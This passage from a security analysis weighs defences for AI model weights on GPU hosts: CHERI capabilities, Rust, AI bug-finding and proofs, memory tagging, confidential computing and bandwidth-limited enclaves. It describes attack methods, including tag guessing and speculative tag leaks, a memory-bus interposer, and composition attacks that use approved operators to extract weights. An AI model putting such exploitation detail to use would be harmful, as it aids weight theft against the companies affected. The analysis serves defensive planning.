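Faily could not tell whether the slowdowns came from capabilities, the Morello chip or mistakes in porting. The driver crashes came from bugs already in FreeBSD, which caused CHERI to raise exceptions that the kernel did not handle. In a sense the hardware worked as intended, but a company that moved a GPU driver to CHERI could expect the same kind of crashes.

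The trial also identified three enablers. CHERI's tools found memory errors that other tools missed, and code quality generally improved. One team thought it worthwhile to test software on Morello even if it would later run on ordinary processors. Porting was fairly easy for the amount of code involved. One team added or changed 49 lines in a library of 216,650, or 0.023 per cent, which is very close to the KDE result. Faily warns that such figures leave out the time spent finding those lines, and that low-level code may be harder to port.

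The NumPy case matters most for machine learning. A team working on drone software couldn't install a Python package because it depended on NumPy and SciPy, which nobody had ported to CheriBSD. NumPy provides the arrays that most Python machine-learning code uses, and SciPy adds scientific algorithms. A catalogue of 10,000 packages can therefore lack two of the first libraries an AI company would install. The gap suggests that the existing ports reflect the needs of desktops and web servers, and that AI companies would have to pay to port much of their own software stack. It is only weak evidence that porting is difficult, since both libraries are open source and somebody could port them.

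Faily also identified five ways in which a badly configured CHERI system could add weaknesses:

- Compartments can leak information through shared data, especially when C++ objects cross the boundary.
- Programs that mismanage the objects used to set up compartments can leak memory.
- A pointer to freed memory keeps working while its capability remains valid.
- The compiler's default settings trade some protection for compatibility.
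- Developers who cannot tell a tool's bug from a security feature may make insecure changes just to get the program running.

The third is partly out of date, because CheriBSD has revocation for user programs. Faily doubted that existing code would remain fully compatible with revocation turned on. The compiler defaults are a more lasting concern, and he recommended removing the insecure ones even if that meant more porting work. He called the claim that legacy code needs only minimal changes "contestable".

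The teams did little to test security. Most ran their usual functional tests, plus a few improvised out-of-bounds accesses. The trial is therefore good evidence about the work of adopting CHERI but weak evidence about how well it resists attack.

*Unlocking the Future*, a post from the CHERI Alliance, the trade body that promotes the technology, does not dispute the findings and treats the study as a roadmap. It describes the tools as immature "at the time of the study" and points to later progress in stability. Later groups of companies in the loan scheme do seem to have found CHERI on Morello easier to use. The first group rated its ease of use 6.9 out of 10, the second 7.3 and the third 8.2. However, the third group had only four members, and the organisers had become stricter about whom they accepted. Of the documentation, all three groups rated the Linux and Android material lowest,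 and that is the part a GPU host would need.

### Money since 2025

Government support continued after the programme ended. *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, offered up to £3 million for companies with CHERI chips close to market and up to £1.5 million to find their first customers. The CHERI Research Centre opened at Cambridge the same year. It works on hardware, software and standards, and runs its website on a Morello machine.

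In November 2025 the government announced a larger package, described in UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*. Almost £15 million went to three chip companies and £6.1 million to five software projects. One of the software projects will prepare CheriBSD's security features for the main version of FreeBSD. EnSilica is making a microcontroller for vehicles and factories, and SCI Semiconductor is making one for critical infrastructure. LowRISC, a non-profit chip developer, is working on a 64-bit core that can run Linux, but it intends the core for security platforms such as OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust.

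Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called CHERI a strategic imperative in a keynote in March 2026, but said its supporters still needed to quantify the returns, keep cutting the cost of adoption, and show that no better strategy exists at scale. The same month, Eftimakis (2026), in *Progress of the Alliance*, announced the first two products to pass the CHERI Alliance's certification, which checks compatibility, not security. Both were processor designs for other companies to build into chips. Neither these designs nor the chips in the November package are server processors. Morello is still the closest to one, but it is a prototype, and producing it took £37.5 million of public money and about £100 million in other spending, mostly by Arm.

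## The case for software fixes and memory tagging

Most of the world's servers run on Intel or AMD processors, and neither company sells one with capability hardware. An AI company that wants safer hosts soon can change its software this year, and memory tagging, a lighter hardware check, already works in millions of phones. The case against waiting for CHERI holds even if both measures are imperfect, as long as together they remove exploitable flaws sooner than a new kind of processor could.

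### New code in Rust

The best evidence for safer languages comes from Google's Android. Its engineers left most of the old C and C++ in place and wrote a growing share of new code in Rust. According to The Hacker News (2025), Android's yearly count of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that such flaws fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The usual industry figure is about 70 per cent.

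Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also compared the languages by vulnerabilities per line of code. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for its C and C++ was about 1,000 per million. The comparison probably makes Rust look safer than it is, because people have searched the C and C++ for much longer and one flaw is a tiny sample. But if 50 more flaws remained undiscovered in the Rust, the rate would still be only about 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the C and C++ figure. The Rust changes also spent about 25 per cent less time in review, so the added safety did not slow Google down.

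About 4 per cent of Android's Rust is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer may do things that the compiler cannot check. Drivers need them to access hardware. The one flaw was a buffer overflow in an image decoder, which Google fixed before release. Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attack anyway, because it puts inaccessible pages around large buffers.

Linux has accepted Rust code since version 6.1 in 2022, and its maintainers stopped calling the support experimental in December 2025. Android's version of Linux 6.12 includes Google's first production driver in Rust, and Google is helping to write a Rust driver for GPUs. However, nearly all of the kernel on a GPU host is still C, and writing new code in Rust does not fix the old code.

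In 2024 DARPA, which also paid for the early CHERI work, opened a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to deal with the old code. It aims to produce tools that write Rust as a skilled programmer would. This is difficult because a C program does not record how long an array is or which part of the program must free it, and the Rust compiler needs both facts. A tool can avoid the problem by marking almost everything unsafe, but then the translation keeps the old errors. TRACTOR therefore depends on better tools being developed, and Android's figures are evidence only about code that people wrote in Rust from the start.

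### AI that finds bugs

AI models can now find flaws in existing code faster than people can repair them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

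Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations in April 2026 so that they could search their own software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 by early June. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of these the partners have fixed. A public count exists for open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list, gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) published those for November.

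| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Some of these flaws are the kind a weight thief needs. Anthropic's list includes two use-after-free errors in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program raise its own privileges. It also includes a flaw in runc, the program that many container systems use to start containers, that let a malicious container image write to the host's files. Runc is written mainly in Go, and the flaw was a mistake about file links, so neither Rust nor a pointer check would have helped. AI can find other kinds of flaws besides memory errors, although it finds memory errors most easily because they tend to crash the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of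 using language models to find logic bugs, which seldom cause a crash, and the simplest methods worked best.

Repair is the weak point. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. Anthropic says this human review limits the rate. Volunteers then have to write the patches, and by May several had already asked the company to slow down, according to an Anthropic update that longform.social quotes.

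VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes a harsher view, counting only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traced the gap to definitions. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better guide to whether software is getting safer. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so both have something to gain from their own interpretation. VulnCheck's more serious complaint is that the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily tested file-transfer program, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as low-severity and not yet judged nine.

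An AI company protecting its own hosts is better placed to find and fix flaws than curl's volunteers. It can search the exact versions it runs, pay people to check the results, install patches without waiting for anyone, and remove features it does not use. It cannot do all of this for NVIDIA's proprietary libraries. RAND's SL5 attacker also needs only one usable flaw, and the company cannot easily tell when it has found the last one.

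### AI that proves their absence

A proof can show that a program has no flaws left to find, within the proof's assumptions. Proofs about real programs used to be rare because they took so much labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

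Anthropic began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs and watch for crashes. Each test became a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof checker, verified them. The work covered 239 tests and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude patched bugs along the way, hundreds of them according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

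The project described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) produced 180 million lines of proofs. In OpenNET, about 600,000 lines of proof cover a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. At that ratio, a program of 5 million instructions would need about 170 million lines, no more than this project produced. So length alone would not rule out proofs for a kernel or a GPU driver.

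Other obstacles matter more. Each of the proved programs runs as a single thread, whereas a kernel runs on many cores at once while devices write to its memory. The programs were compiled for RISC-V, and most GPU hosts use x86 or Arm. Work on x86 is at an early stage. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what is probably the first published proof to cover the complete run of an ordinary x86 Linux program. Proofs also need a specification of what the software should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing it has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. A specification that software never touches memory outside its buffers is fairly short, but one that it never gives one user's GPU memory to another would have to describe the GPU.

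Claude has already proved that one part of the host, the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format, follows the format's published standard. Both Anthropic's and Leip's methods also work on compiled code, so a company might in principle prove properties of a library without seeing its source code.

### How a four-bit tag catches an error

Memory tagging is meant to catch the memory errors that remain while software is being fixed. The processor keeps a 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes of memory, and the program keeps a matching tag in the unused upper bits of each pointer. On every access to tagged memory, the hardware compares the two and raises a fault if they differ. Pointers stay 64 bits long, so programs, libraries and the kernel can call one another as before.

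In the GPU driver example, the allocator picks a tag for the 4,096-byte buffer, say 9, assigns it to each of the buffer's 256 blocks of 16 bytes, and returns a pointer that also carries 9. The next object in memory has another tag, say 4. When the driver's loop runs one step too far and writes at byte 4,096, the pointer's tag doesn't match the memory's tag, so the processor stops the write.

The same check catches the use of freed memory. When the driver frees the buffer, the allocator gives those blocks a new tag, so the old pointer's tag no longer matches. Tagging is ahead of CHERI here on servers today, because Linux and Apple's kernels can both tag the kernel heap, while the server-class CHERI designs leave it open to these errors.

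Tags are coarser than capabilities. A 100-byte buffer takes up seven 16-byte blocks, or 112 bytes, so an overflow of up to 12 bytes stays within the last block and goes undetected. An overflow from one field to another inside the same object also goes undetected. With only 16 tag values, different objects must share tags. The allocator can give neighbouring objects different tags, which catches every overflow into the next object. It cannot guarantee a mismatch for a pointer to an arbitrary location, and with random tags such a pointer matches 1 time in 16.

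An attacker can repeatedly attack a defence that stops 15 attempts out of 16. If each attempt faces a new random tag, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (15/16)^*n*.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 11 | 51% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 47 | 95% |

An attack that has to guess two independent tags succeeds 1 time in 256, so it needs about 180 attempts for an even chance of success. Each failure normally crashes the program and leaves a record. A phone's owner may notice the crashes, but an inference server usually restarts automatically, and a company with thousands of identical hosts gives the attacker thousands of places to try. The defence therefore depends a good deal on how the operator responds. If the operator treats the first tag fault as an attack and takes the host offline, the attacker gets one try per host, but still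 has an even chance of success after about 180 hosts.

### Leaking the tag

An attacker who can learn the tag does not have to guess it. *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) showed how to learn tags on Google's Pixel 8 phones, the first devices with Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE). Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. They discard the results of wrong predictions, but the discarded work can still affect the timing of later operations. On the Pixel 8, that timing revealed whether a tag had matched. Discarded work never raises a fault, so the attacker could test tags without crashing anything. The method leaked a tag in under four seconds with a success rate above 95 per cent, and the team used it to bypass tag-based defences in the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel.

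Apple had already decided that the original MTE was too weak for defence and worked with Arm on an enhanced version. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the system it built on this, which is always on in the iPhone 17 and protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes. The main changes were:

- Every check is synchronous, meaning that the fault comes before the access takes effect. MTE also has a faster mode that reports errors later and leaves attackers a gap.
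- A pointer to tagged memory can no longer stray freely into untagged memory. The original MTE did not check untagged memory at all. On a GPU host that would matter for any staging buffer of weights that the allocator had left untagged.
- The tag's value cannot influence the instructions that the processor runs early, which closes the route that Kim and colleagues used.

Apple's attack team tried to adapt six real exploit chains to the new system by swapping in other bugs, but could not rebuild any of them. ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026) recounts how three outsiders with an AI assistant used two bugs to get past the protection on Apple's M5 chip in five days. Apple had spent about five years designing that protection. Tagging still helped, since the attackers needed two bugs and an original idea where one ordinary bug might once have been enough. But an SL5 operation could employ a thousand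 people, far more than the three behind this attack.

Tagging also helps defenders find errors. In *MTE as a microscope*, Avraham and Ke (2026) describe kernel crashes on Apple devices that they had never seen before. One came from a timing error in the networking code that had left no trace on phones without memory tagging.

### When servers will have it

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Arm publishes the MTE specification | 2019 |
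| Arm publishes the enhanced version | 2022 |
| First product, the Pixel 8 | October 2023 |
| Intel and AMD first mention ChkTag | August 2025 |
| Apple ships the enhanced version, always on | 2025 |

MTE took about four years to go from specification to a first product, and about six to reach a product that used it by default. The enhanced version took three years, at a company that designs its own chips and operating system.

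Few server processors offer memory tagging. Ampere, which makes Arm server processors, has chips that support MTE, according to 3DTested's *AMD and Intel celebrate first anniversary of x86 alliance*. Intel and AMD have agreed on a common x86 design called ChkTag. In *ChkTag*, a post on Intel's community site, Evangelista describes it as suitable for operating system kernels, hypervisors and firmware as well as applications, with control over which instructions make the check. He gives no date for products, and 3DTested found no obligation on either company to ship by a particular time. Intel has begun to adapt Linux for ChkTag, according to Phoronix.

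If ChkTag moved at MTE's pace, counting from August 2025, the first processors would arrive in about 2029 and ChkTag would be used by default in about 2031. Intel and AMD can learn from Arm's mistakes and might be quicker, but tagging will probably reach x86 hosts too late for the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Once it arrives, adoption should be easy. HWCooling's *Intel and AMD agree on future of x86 CPUs* explains that software built for ChkTag will run unchanged on older processors, only without the protection. A company could therefore install one version of its software everywhere and replace servers on its normal schedule. Capabilities don't allow this, because a program compiled for 128-bit pointers cannot run on a processor that doesn't support them.

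### The replies from CHERI's side

CHERI's designers count safe languages such as Rust, along with formal proof, among the useful tools. But Android's success with new code does not fix the old C and C++ code that a host uses every time it opens a file. Capabilities would also check the unsafe blocks in Rust and the C libraries that Rust and Python programs call.

They object to tagging, as they do to address randomization, because an attacker can guess or learn the secret. The arithmetic above supports this objection as far as spatial errors go. They can also argue that tags do not create compartments. With only 16 values, tags cannot give each of many components its own private memory, and nothing in the scheme stops compromised code from making pointers with other tags.

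AI has made the old argument for removing whole classes of bugs more urgent. If finding a flaw takes almost no effort, an attacker can look for one that the defender has not yet patched, and Anthropic's figures suggest that there are plenty. Galois, which sells formal verification, makes this case in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, and Anthropic introduced its own proofs with a similar warning that standard defences are no longer enough. Both were arguing for proofs, but the same reasoning supports CHERI equally well, since the hardware blocks an out-of-bounds access whether or not anyone has found the bug behind it.

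There are two problems with using it for CHERI. First, an attacker with a supply of known bugs could still crash a CHERI host repeatedly, so the operator would have to keep patching, though the bugs would be less dangerous. Second, cheap AI labour changes the cost comparison. Chisnall's estimate of hundreds of dollars a line for a rewrite assumes human programmers, and much of CHERI's appeal depends on that rewrite being unaffordable. AI should make porting to CHERI cheaper too, but the main expense is new processors, and AI does less to speed up chip manufacturing.

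### Tests that could settle it

The dispute depends partly on how many usable flaws the host contains, which two independent searches could estimate. Suppose two teams with different AI models search the same Linux kernel and GPU driver and each finds 100 flaws. If 80 are the same, the total is probably near 125 (100 × 100 / 80), and patching could plausibly fix them all. If only 10 are the same, the total is nearer 1,000. The method underestimates the total when some flaws are harder to find than others, as they surely are, so a small overlap would be more trustworthy than a large one.

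The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. VulnCheck treats the rise as a failure, but duplicates would also rise if searchers were starting to exhaust the easier flaws. The ledger covers too many projects, and mixes too many kinds of report, to show whether this is happening in the kernel.

In the second test, one team would attack both an Ampere machine with tagging switched on and a Morello board running CheriBSD, with the same AI tools and the same amount of time for each. The team could use Apple's method of replaying known exploits and substituting new bugs, which would work on servers. Apple ran its tests on its own products, and Britain's defence trial barely attempted this kind of test on Morello. The bugs should include some use-after-free errors in the kernel, where tagging might well protect better than CHERI.

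Researchers need to verify harder code than they have so far. A machine-checked proof that one real GPU driver module, running on several cores, never accesses memory outside its buffers would strengthen the case for software fixes more than proofs about many more single-threaded libraries. It would also show what has to be assumed about the GPU.

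## The case for taking the host out of the trusted base

Safer languages, memory tags and capabilities all aim to make the host more trustworthy. Another strategy is to encrypt the weights so that only the accelerator (the GPU or a similar chip) can read them. This takes the host out of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. A kernel error would then expose only ciphertext.

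Thiergart and colleagues chose this strategy for their draft SL5 standard, which does not mention CHERI or any other memory-safe hardware. The omission is some evidence of their priorities, because the draft concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead, and adopting a new kind of host processor would be such a measure. But the draft is only version 0.1, and the task force expects to revise it significantly.

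### What the draft requires of the accelerator

The central requirement, control SC-49, treats the accelerator and the host as separate security domains. The accelerator sets which parts of its memory the host can reach, and even an attacker with full control of the host cannot override those limits. The accelerator must cut off the host's access before it decrypts incoming data, and it must finish encrypting its results before it restores access.

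Other controls support this one. The manufacturer builds an identity key into each chip so that a remote computer can check, before sending any data, that the accelerator is genuine and running approved firmware. The chip stores its keys where the host cannot read them and encrypts its links to other accelerators. It runs only signed code, including the small programs, called operators, that carry out each step of a model's arithmetic. The draft also requires tamper protection around the computing cores, where the weights have to be unencrypted.

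With such a chip, the host would still load the model through its page cache and staging buffers, but as ciphertext, so the copies left in host memory after a restart or a save would be useless without the key.

The accelerators and their hosts sit in Weight Enclaves, isolated groups of machines inside a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave stays in one building and runs only software that the company has tested and signed, and nobody can write code interactively there. AI models that run their own research experiments do so on machines outside the enclave. These rules give attackers fewer ways in, whatever flaws the host has. In *Security*, a talk about data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that everything that makes a system more complex gives attackers more to work with. She left open what a radically simpler training system would look like.

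### How long the weights would take to leave

The final safeguard is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it still works even if an attacker controls every host in the enclave. Under the draft, which gives no figure, companies choose a limit based on the size of their models and the threat they face.

The time needed is the model's size in bits divided by the rate. The table uses the 805 GB DeepSeek-V4-Pro file and a smaller model, Llama 3 70B, which *GuardAIn* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues) lists at 147 GB. The last column shows how much useful text the same link could carry, assuming four bytes per token (a word or part of a word).

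| Outbound limit | 805 GB model | 147 GB model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 18 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.1 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 7.5 days | 33 hours | 310,000 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 75 days | 14 days | 31,000 |
| 100 kbit/s | 2 years | 136 days | 3,100 |

At 1 Mbit/s, about 600 researchers or AI agents could each receive 50 tokens a second. A thief would need the whole link for 75 days to copy the larger model, which would block everyone else's work. With a tenth of the link, he would need about two years. He could finish faster if he controlled ten enclaves holding the same model and took a tenth of the file from each. He could also reduce the precision of the weights before sending them. Storing Llama 3 70B at 8 bits per weight would halve its size, but this method would help him less with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose file already averages about four bits per weight.

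The limit suits internal research much better than a public service. Sending 50 tokens a second to 20,000 people takes 32 Mbit/s, which is enough to copy out the 805 GB file in a little over two days. The draft avoids this problem by covering only internal use, on the grounds that the value of the most advanced models will increasingly come from automating AI research. It suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only an experiment's plan for weaker models to carry out. In her talk, Thiergart asked whether companies could keep serving models at all at SL5.

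Enclaves are also not allowed to connect directly to one another, so any transfer over the limit has to be moved on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible, and they list it as an open question.

Unlike every other remedy discussed so far, an air gap and a bandwidth limit are measures a company can install without waiting for a new processor.

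### GPU confidential computing today

The accelerator in the draft does not exist yet. The closest commercial product is NVIDIA's confidential computing, which arrived with its Hopper GPUs and continues in the Blackwell and Rubin generations. It relies on a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that neither the machine's operator nor a hostile operating system underneath can read it. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of an online guide to AI security, lists both among the off-the-shelf options.

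A typical load works like this:

1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and closes most of its registers and memory to the host.
2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the GPU.
3. A verification service checks signed reports from the CPU and the GPU. The owner of the model then releases the decryption key, which, according to NVIDIA, goes to the virtual machine.
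4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory, encrypts them again with the key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a bounce buffer, a block of ordinary memory that both sides can reach.
5. The GPU copies the data from the bounce buffer and decrypts it inside its protected memory.

Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted. With a suitable CPU, Blackwell can also encrypt its link to the CPU without a bounce buffer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected the whole time they are on the CPU, on the links and in GPU memory.

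That is true for outsiders, but the software inside the virtual machine can read the weights in step 4. That software includes a Linux kernel, NVIDIA's driver, the CUDA libraries and the inference server, which make up most of the code that caused concern in the first place. Confidential computing therefore protects an AI company from its cloud provider much better than from a memory error in its own software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* warns that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection. Thiergart and colleagues likewise object that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's protected environment instead of being controlled by the accelerator itself. The Vera Rubin system extends encryption to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as VentureBeat reported, but the CPUs must still be trusted.

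The GPU's side of the boundary held up fairly well in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an IBM and Ohio State study of a Hopper chip. The researchers read about 4.2 million register locations from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, though 1,042 still returned values whose purpose NVIDIA has mostly not documented. The driver encrypted the content of its commands to the GPU but not the queue's bookkeeping, so a hostile host could reorder, repeat or drop commands. The team could not assess the path that CUDA programs use, because its source code is closed.

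The CPU's protections have done worse. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists protection against devices attached to the memory bus among its goals. Two months later, The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had built such a device for under $1,000 and used it to extract secret keys from the confidential modes of both Intel and AMD processors. They could then also defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads without the promised safeguards. The attack requires physical access to a server, which would be difficult in an SL5 facility, where the draft requires two cleared people to be present at all times. But it shows that when a GPU relies on the CPU to attest to the system's security, breaking the CPU's protections can also defeat the GPU's.

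### A design that does not trust the CPU

The draft's main example of a better design is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research project by Dhar and colleagues on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which Huawei calls neural processing units (NPUs). The later version is called GuardAIn. Dhar and colleagues trust only the NPU and assume that an attacker controls the whole host.

The model's owner encrypts the weights and operators with a key shared only with the NPU. The host copies the ciphertext into the NPU's memory, queues the tasks and gives the command to run. Before decrypting anything, the NPU deletes the host's entries from its address translation unit, so the host can no longer reach the model or the queue. If this step fails, the NPU stops. It then checks the operators and their order against authentication codes from the model's owner and the user, and stops if anyone has added, removed or replaced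 an operator. If these checks pass, it decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts the output with the user's key before the host can copy it. The NPU also rejects any output buffer that overlaps memory already in use, because otherwise the host could give the weights' address as the output location.

The team built this by changing about 2,000 lines of software and firmware on an existing chip, the Ascend 910A. Answers from Llama models generally took less than 0.1 per cent longer. Loading slowed more, because the NPU decrypts 1.6 to 6.1 GB a second, depending on how the software divides the data. At those rates, one GPU's 217 GB share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take between 36 seconds and a little over two minutes to decrypt each time the model loads.

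GuardAIn has only been shown to work on a single NPU, which is too small even for Llama 3 70B. Larger models run across many chips, which would have to encrypt their traffic to one another. The links between Ascend 910A chips carry 60 GB a second, about ten times the NPU's best encryption speed, and Dhar and colleagues say dedicated hardware would be necessary. Blackwell already encrypts such links, so an NVIDIA version of GuardAIn could build on that. *SecNPU*, another design that separates the accelerator's protection from the CPU, exists only in simulation.

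The NPU also has to be trustworthy. Its control processor starts a Linux kernel, so taking the host's kernel out of the trusted base still leaves another, much smaller one in it. GuardAIn does not cover side channels or operator bugs that copy weights into the output.

### What an attacker can still do from the host

Even if the accelerator is perfectly secure, an attacker who controls the host may be able to read prompts and answers. In GuardAIn the user's browser encrypts them, but an ordinary inference server has to read requests to convert them into tokens and group them. This matters at SL5 because the draft also counts a model's inputs and outputs as critical assets. A rival could use the outputs to train an imitation.

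The attacker could also use the model without stealing it, by submitting jobs until someone notices. For someone who wants a few hard problems solved, this may be nearly as good as having the weights. The accelerator could accept only requests encrypted by an approved user, but then the attacker would look for that user's key.

Signed code is still vulnerable to a subtler kind of attack, in which the attacker combines operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues call these composition attacks. For example, the accelerator has to allow matrix multiplication because every language model uses it. But if the host can choose the inputs, it can multiply a block of weights by the identity matrix, which returns the weights unchanged, and then send them out with a copy operation, which is also approved.

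The draft proposes two defences. Firmware can check that operations run in an approved order, as Ascend-CC does, or the company can fuse many operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks. Fusing does not need the chip maker's help but is more work for the company. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning and research into how models work internally. That research is probably the hardest case, since its purpose is to extract information from inside a model.

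Finally, the host still sends commands to the accelerator, and the accelerator's firmware has to interpret them. A signature identifies who wrote the firmware but doesn't guarantee that it is free of memory errors.

### Where capabilities would still help

As long as GPU protection depends on a confidential virtual machine, capabilities and encryption complement each other. Encryption keeps out the server's operator, while capabilities would protect the kernel and driver that handle the unencrypted weights inside the virtual machine. Nobody can buy this combination for Hopper or Blackwell, because their confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor, and neither supports capabilities.

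If accelerators met the draft's requirements in full, capabilities on the host would add little to the secrecy of the weights. An out-of-bounds read in the kernel would return only ciphertext even if the hardware did not catch it, and few companies would replace their processors to prevent that. The remaining reason to use capabilities there would be to protect prompts, answers and the right to submit jobs. For example, a compartment could hold the key that authorises requests, so that a flaw in the code that reads users' files would not let an attacker run the model. Capabilities might be more useful in the accelerator's firmware and in the device that limits bandwidth, because the whole design depends on those two components.

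The accelerator route also needs manufacturers to act. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to make their demands while a chip is still being designed, and they are unsure whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. GuardAIn gives some reason for optimism because it needed no new hardware. A chip maker might be able to add parts of such a design to accelerators already in use through a firmware update, but AI companies could not do this themselves because the chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

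## Which attacks on a GPU host capabilities would stop

Until accelerators can protect the model weights on their own, the host's software has to do it, so the value of capability hardware depends on how many of that software's flaws it would stop attackers from exploiting. Supporters tend to quote figures of 70 and 87 per cent. Both come from real counts, but neither measures what CHERI would stop on a GPU host.

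### The 70 per cent

The older figure comes mainly from Microsoft and Google, both quoted in Moore's *About CHERI* (2025). At the 2019 BlueHat security conference, Matt Miller of Microsoft's Security Response Center reported that memory errors had made up 70 per cent of the company's vulnerabilities year after year from 2006 to 2018. Google's Chromium project found the same share among its serious security bugs. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) cites a 2024 Google estimate that memory errors account for 75 per cent of the flaws used in zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a fix is available.

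These figures show how common memory errors are, but capabilities do not stop all of them. The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors also depends on the software. On Android it has fallen below 20 per cent since Google began writing new code in Rust.

### Microsoft's study of one year's flaws

In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Microsoft security engineers Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) assessed on paper whether CHERI would have stopped each memory-safety vulnerability reported to the company in 2019. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. They counted only flaws that it would stop every time, not those it would make harder to exploit.

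Gülmez, Englund and colleagues (2024), in *Mon CHÉRI*, break the result down into three parts:

| Protection | Share of the 2019 flaws | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities in their default form | 31% | 31% |
| Protection against reading uninitialised memory | 12% | 43% |
| Revocation of pointers to freed heap memory | 24% | 67% |

The running totals match Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022), which gives about 43 per cent for spatial safety combined with existing defences and almost 70 per cent once heap temporal safety is added. Those defences probably consist mostly of clearing memory before use, which CHERI's designers assume.

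Revocation accounts for more than a third of the memory errors that CHERI would stop. CheriBSD supports revocation for user programs but not for its kernel. If kernel memory errors came in the same mix as Microsoft's, a CHERI kernel today would stop about 43 per cent of them.

The two-thirds figure is also a share of memory errors, not of all flaws. If memory errors make up 70 per cent of flaws and CHERI stops 67 per cent of those errors, it stops about 47 per cent of all flaws.

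The share of memory errors that capabilities would catch also depends on the mix of spatial and temporal errors. In Microsoft's 2019 data, 44 per cent of memory errors were spatial and 29 per cent temporal. A later survey of flaws from 2015 to 2022, which *Mon CHÉRI* also cites, found that 18 per cent were spatial and 49 per cent temporal. Capabilities without revocation would catch far fewer errors with this later mix than with Microsoft's.

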